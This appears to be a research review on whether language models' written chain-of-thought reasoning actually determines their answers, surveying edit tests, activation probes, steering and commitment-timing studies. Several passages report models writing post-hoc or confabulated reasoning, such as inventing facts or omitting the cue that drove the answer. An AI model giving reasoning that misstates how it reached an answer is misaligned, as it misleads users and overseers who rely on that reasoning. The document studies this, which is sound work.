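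One AQuA question asks what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. (The paper calls this the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.) The model followed the altered reasoning even though the question still gave 24%.

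Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on sums, answers changed less often when the problems were easier or the model was larger.

### What an edit can and can't show

These tests are hard to interpret because the reasoning usually names the answer near its end. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions they had answered correctly. Replacing the right answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40% to 58% of the final answers wrong, although the evidence was still in the prompt. Deleting a step made only 5% to 11% wrong. The final answers therefore depended on the reasoning, but apparently more on the answer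 it named than on any single step.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have ignored a corrupted step or repaired it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could sometimes answer correctly after corrupted reasoning even when researchers removed the question. Without the question, the models couldn't have solved the problem from scratch, so they must have recovered the answer from the faulty text.

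A model might also behave differently because it notices the tampering. This is probably a minor problem, since Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models detected such edits only slightly better than chance.

### Reading the answer before the first step

A probe avoids these problems by leaving the text alone. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no questions:

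- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement follow from a description of how three objects are arranged?
- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sports plausible?

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

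w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no")

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also took 50 correct replies for each task and replaced the reasoning with dots or with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

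| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Probe score | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social rules | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% / 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic | 65.4% / 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logic in all five models, scoring 0.69 to 0.78 in the four other than Gemma 2 9B. Logic was the task where reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most, but reasoning helped the other four more on other tasks. On anachronisms and social rules, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything.

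The two methods don't always agree. On the sports questions, the probe predicted Gemma's answers well, yet dots changed half of them, about as many as guessing would. Gemma got 78% right when asked for a direct answer, so the dots may have interfered with its answers. On the logic questions, dots changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, but the probe scored just 0.69, so a low probe score doesn't prove that the answer is still undecided.

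### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe can pick up something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote its reply:

new activations = old activations + α · w

This is called steering. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, the researchers pushed the model equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

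Steering along w changed more answers than the control did in every model and on every task. The difference was especially clear in the two largest models. Strong steering in random directions also changed up to about half the answers, as expected if the model were guessing.

The steered models wrote reasoning to go with their new answers. One model supported the wrong verdict on a sentence about Lionel Messi by stating that he is a basketball player. The researchers call this confabulation, because the model invents a fact that supports its answer. They call another error non-entailment, where the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

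Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows a model reasoning competently towards a fixed conclusion, rather than a model damaged by steering. But in a random sample of 200 steered replies that they rechecked, only 47 were confabulations. The grader had originally put 108 in a third category, for replies with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. Many of the changed answers may therefore come from damaged reasoning.

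Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer word directly, without altering any earlier decision. The researchers didn't try stopping the steering just before the answer, which would have distinguished a direct effect on the answer from an effect on an earlier decision.

With gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that training to reason makes a model's answer depend more on what it writes.

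### The car wash problem in an open model

A reasoning model can stick with a bad first idea even when it thinks before answering. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the car wash question 210 times, using the same five prompts as the first Claude study, with thinking on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear answer in the other six runs. It failed in all 42 runs with the four-step prompt, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been right in 17 of 20 runs with that prompt.

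Nine of the ten right answers came with thinking on, but even then the model was wrong in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the prompt. In one run with thinking on, it considered walking speed, the weather and effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, and moved on without deciding whether it was.

In an earlier run, thinking had appeared to help much more. Jo found that a 1,024-token limit had cut off many replies before they reached an answer, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the limit rose to 4,096.

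Jo then looked for the answer in the activations with an existing tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before Qwen stated its recommendation, the tool answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies (68%), compared with 17% for unrelated texts. It worked only when the question named both options. When Jo asked an open question about the coming answer, the tool usually failed, even if its input included that answer.

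This is weak evidence that Qwen's answer was already settled. The tool read "walk" in 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving, so its readings didn't predict the answer. It may have detected that a short distance suggests walking, which is true of the question whatever the model answers. Jo checked that the words near each reading didn't explain the result, but a question about the same trip without the car would be a better comparison than recipes and philosophy.

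### The sentence after which the answer is fixed

An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on math competition problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence of the reasoning, they stopped the model, made it answer, and recorded its confidence p, the probability of its preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest increase:

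Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so confidence usually jumped instead of growing steadily. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's. Afterward, the models often hedged and rechecked their work, but their preferred answer stayed the same.

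To confirm that the later text mattered less, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first case the model was given only the altered part, with no later text that might correct it, while in the second it was also given the whole first part intact. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so errors after the boundary can still influence the answer.

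If the rest of the reasoning adds nothing, software can skip it. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary and stop the model there. The largest saving across models and benchmarks was 55% of the reasoning tokens, though the paper's conclusion gives the maximum as 35%. Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its original accuracy with 39% fewer tokens, and 98% with 26% fewer.

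Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the timing without a probe and without interrupting the model. At each token, they compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The preference counted as stable once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and kept favouring it until the verdict appeared.

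Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines and then answer whether the sum of four numbers was even. The answer came after about 43 tokens on average, and the model's preference between yes and no became stable 17 tokens earlier. When the task was to compare two sums, the preference became stable 31 tokens before the answer, almost as soon as the model began to write.

A stable preference wasn't always correct. The model got 84% of the comparisons right, but eight of its wrong answers were also stable about 19 tokens in advance. Steering could shift δ slightly but rarely changed the answer.

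### Problems the model can't answer directly

If models settle early because they can already answer, the effect should weaken on harder problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, where many questions only require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They measured how early a probe could predict the final answer and how early another language model could predict it from the text alone.

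On MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 replies. When asked about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed.

On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, it improved at almost the same pace as the accuracy of the model that read only the text. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the probe and the text-only model was about half as large as on MMLU, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was less clear.

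Tasks that require step-by-step work show the effect most clearly. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) includes a task where the model counts digits and says whether the total is odd or even. A probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the model's preferred answer usually became stable and correct only near the end of the reasoning.

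Scalena and colleagues' results fit this pattern too, because they kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. On those problems, the answer settled partway through the reasoning, and in some replies the model first favoured and then dropped one or more other answers. Those replies were more than twice as long as the rest. The point where the answer settled depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but the study had already excluded the easiest problems for each model, so it couldn't have found much early commitment of the kind seen on MMLU.

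In the same selection, the researchers dropped problems on which reasoning didn't make the model much more confident in the right answer. This excludes cases where a model starts out confident in a wrong answer and its reasoning supports that answer to the end, as seems to happen with Qwen3-8B and the car wash. A model that fails to answer a question directly may therefore have no preference yet, in which case reasoning can supply one, or it may have a strong preference for the wrong answer. These studies provide much better evidence about the first case than about the second.

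### Readable but not final

A probe may also find an answer that the model is about to mention and then reject. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. A probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to find the final answer at the same position was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

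The researchers also copied activations from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. In 70% of cases, the model then named the first candidate instead, but its final answer almost never changed. They hadn't planned this test in advance and didn't set a limit for what would count as no effect.

Their second experiment had the opposite result. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option the model would mention, even before the model had named any option. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one only 12%, so it was detecting the model's preference rather than the correct answer. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so we don't know why the results differ. The kind of question is a plausible reason, since a model can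 answer many MMLU questions from memory.

Results also depend on the point in the reasoning at which the probe is applied. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model's decision was no easier to predict from its activations than from the text until three-quarters of the way through its reasoning. The probe scored 0.976 at the end, but the paper points out that by then it may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written.

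Even when a model does favour an answer early, reasoning can change it. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about printing part of a list in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and switched to the right answer, as did the probe's prediction. Misleading reasoning also changed 70% of Gemma's answers about anachronisms, even though a probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

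### What this means for the order of a prompt

Reasoning first should change the answer when the model needs an intermediate result that it can't work out internally, as in algebra or counting. It makes much less difference when the model can already answer. A developer can check this by asking the same questions with and without reasoning and counting how often the answers differ. If they differ 5% of the time, accuracy can't rise by more than 5 points. Where possible, the developer should prevent the model from reasoning before it gives the direct answers, because Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason when asked only for an answer.

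When the answer is already settled, written reasoning takes extra time and can still lower accuracy. On the anachronisms task, a probe could predict Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers with a score of 0.988 before the model wrote any reasoning. Reasoning then lowered the model's accuracy from 77.6% to 67.2%, as it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

A reasoning model's answer has most likely settled during the hidden reasoning, so the order of the visible reply probably has little effect on the answer. Outsiders can't check this with probes on the leading commercial models because those models' activations aren't available.

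An explanation that comes before the answer may not show how the model reached it, even when every step looks relevant. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models usually wrote at least one step that lastingly changed the expected outcome by 0.1 or more. But when the prompt contained a cue, such as an expert's opinion that the answer was B, most replies had no such step. These replies could mislead a reader, as could the arguments for option A that models wrote after seeing only examples with that answer.

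Signs of doubt in the written reasoning are only a rough guide to whether the answer was already settled. In DeepSeek-R1's replies to MMLU questions, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout, but they still occurred. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that steps that affect the answer are often mixed with steps that don't, so a reader can't trust the first half and skip the rest.

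Checking the argument itself works better, though it can miss false premises. Anyone can see that limes can't be both the cheapest fruit and not the cheapest. But the claim that Messi plays basketball does support the conclusion drawn from it, so only someone who knows who Messi is would notice that the claim is false.
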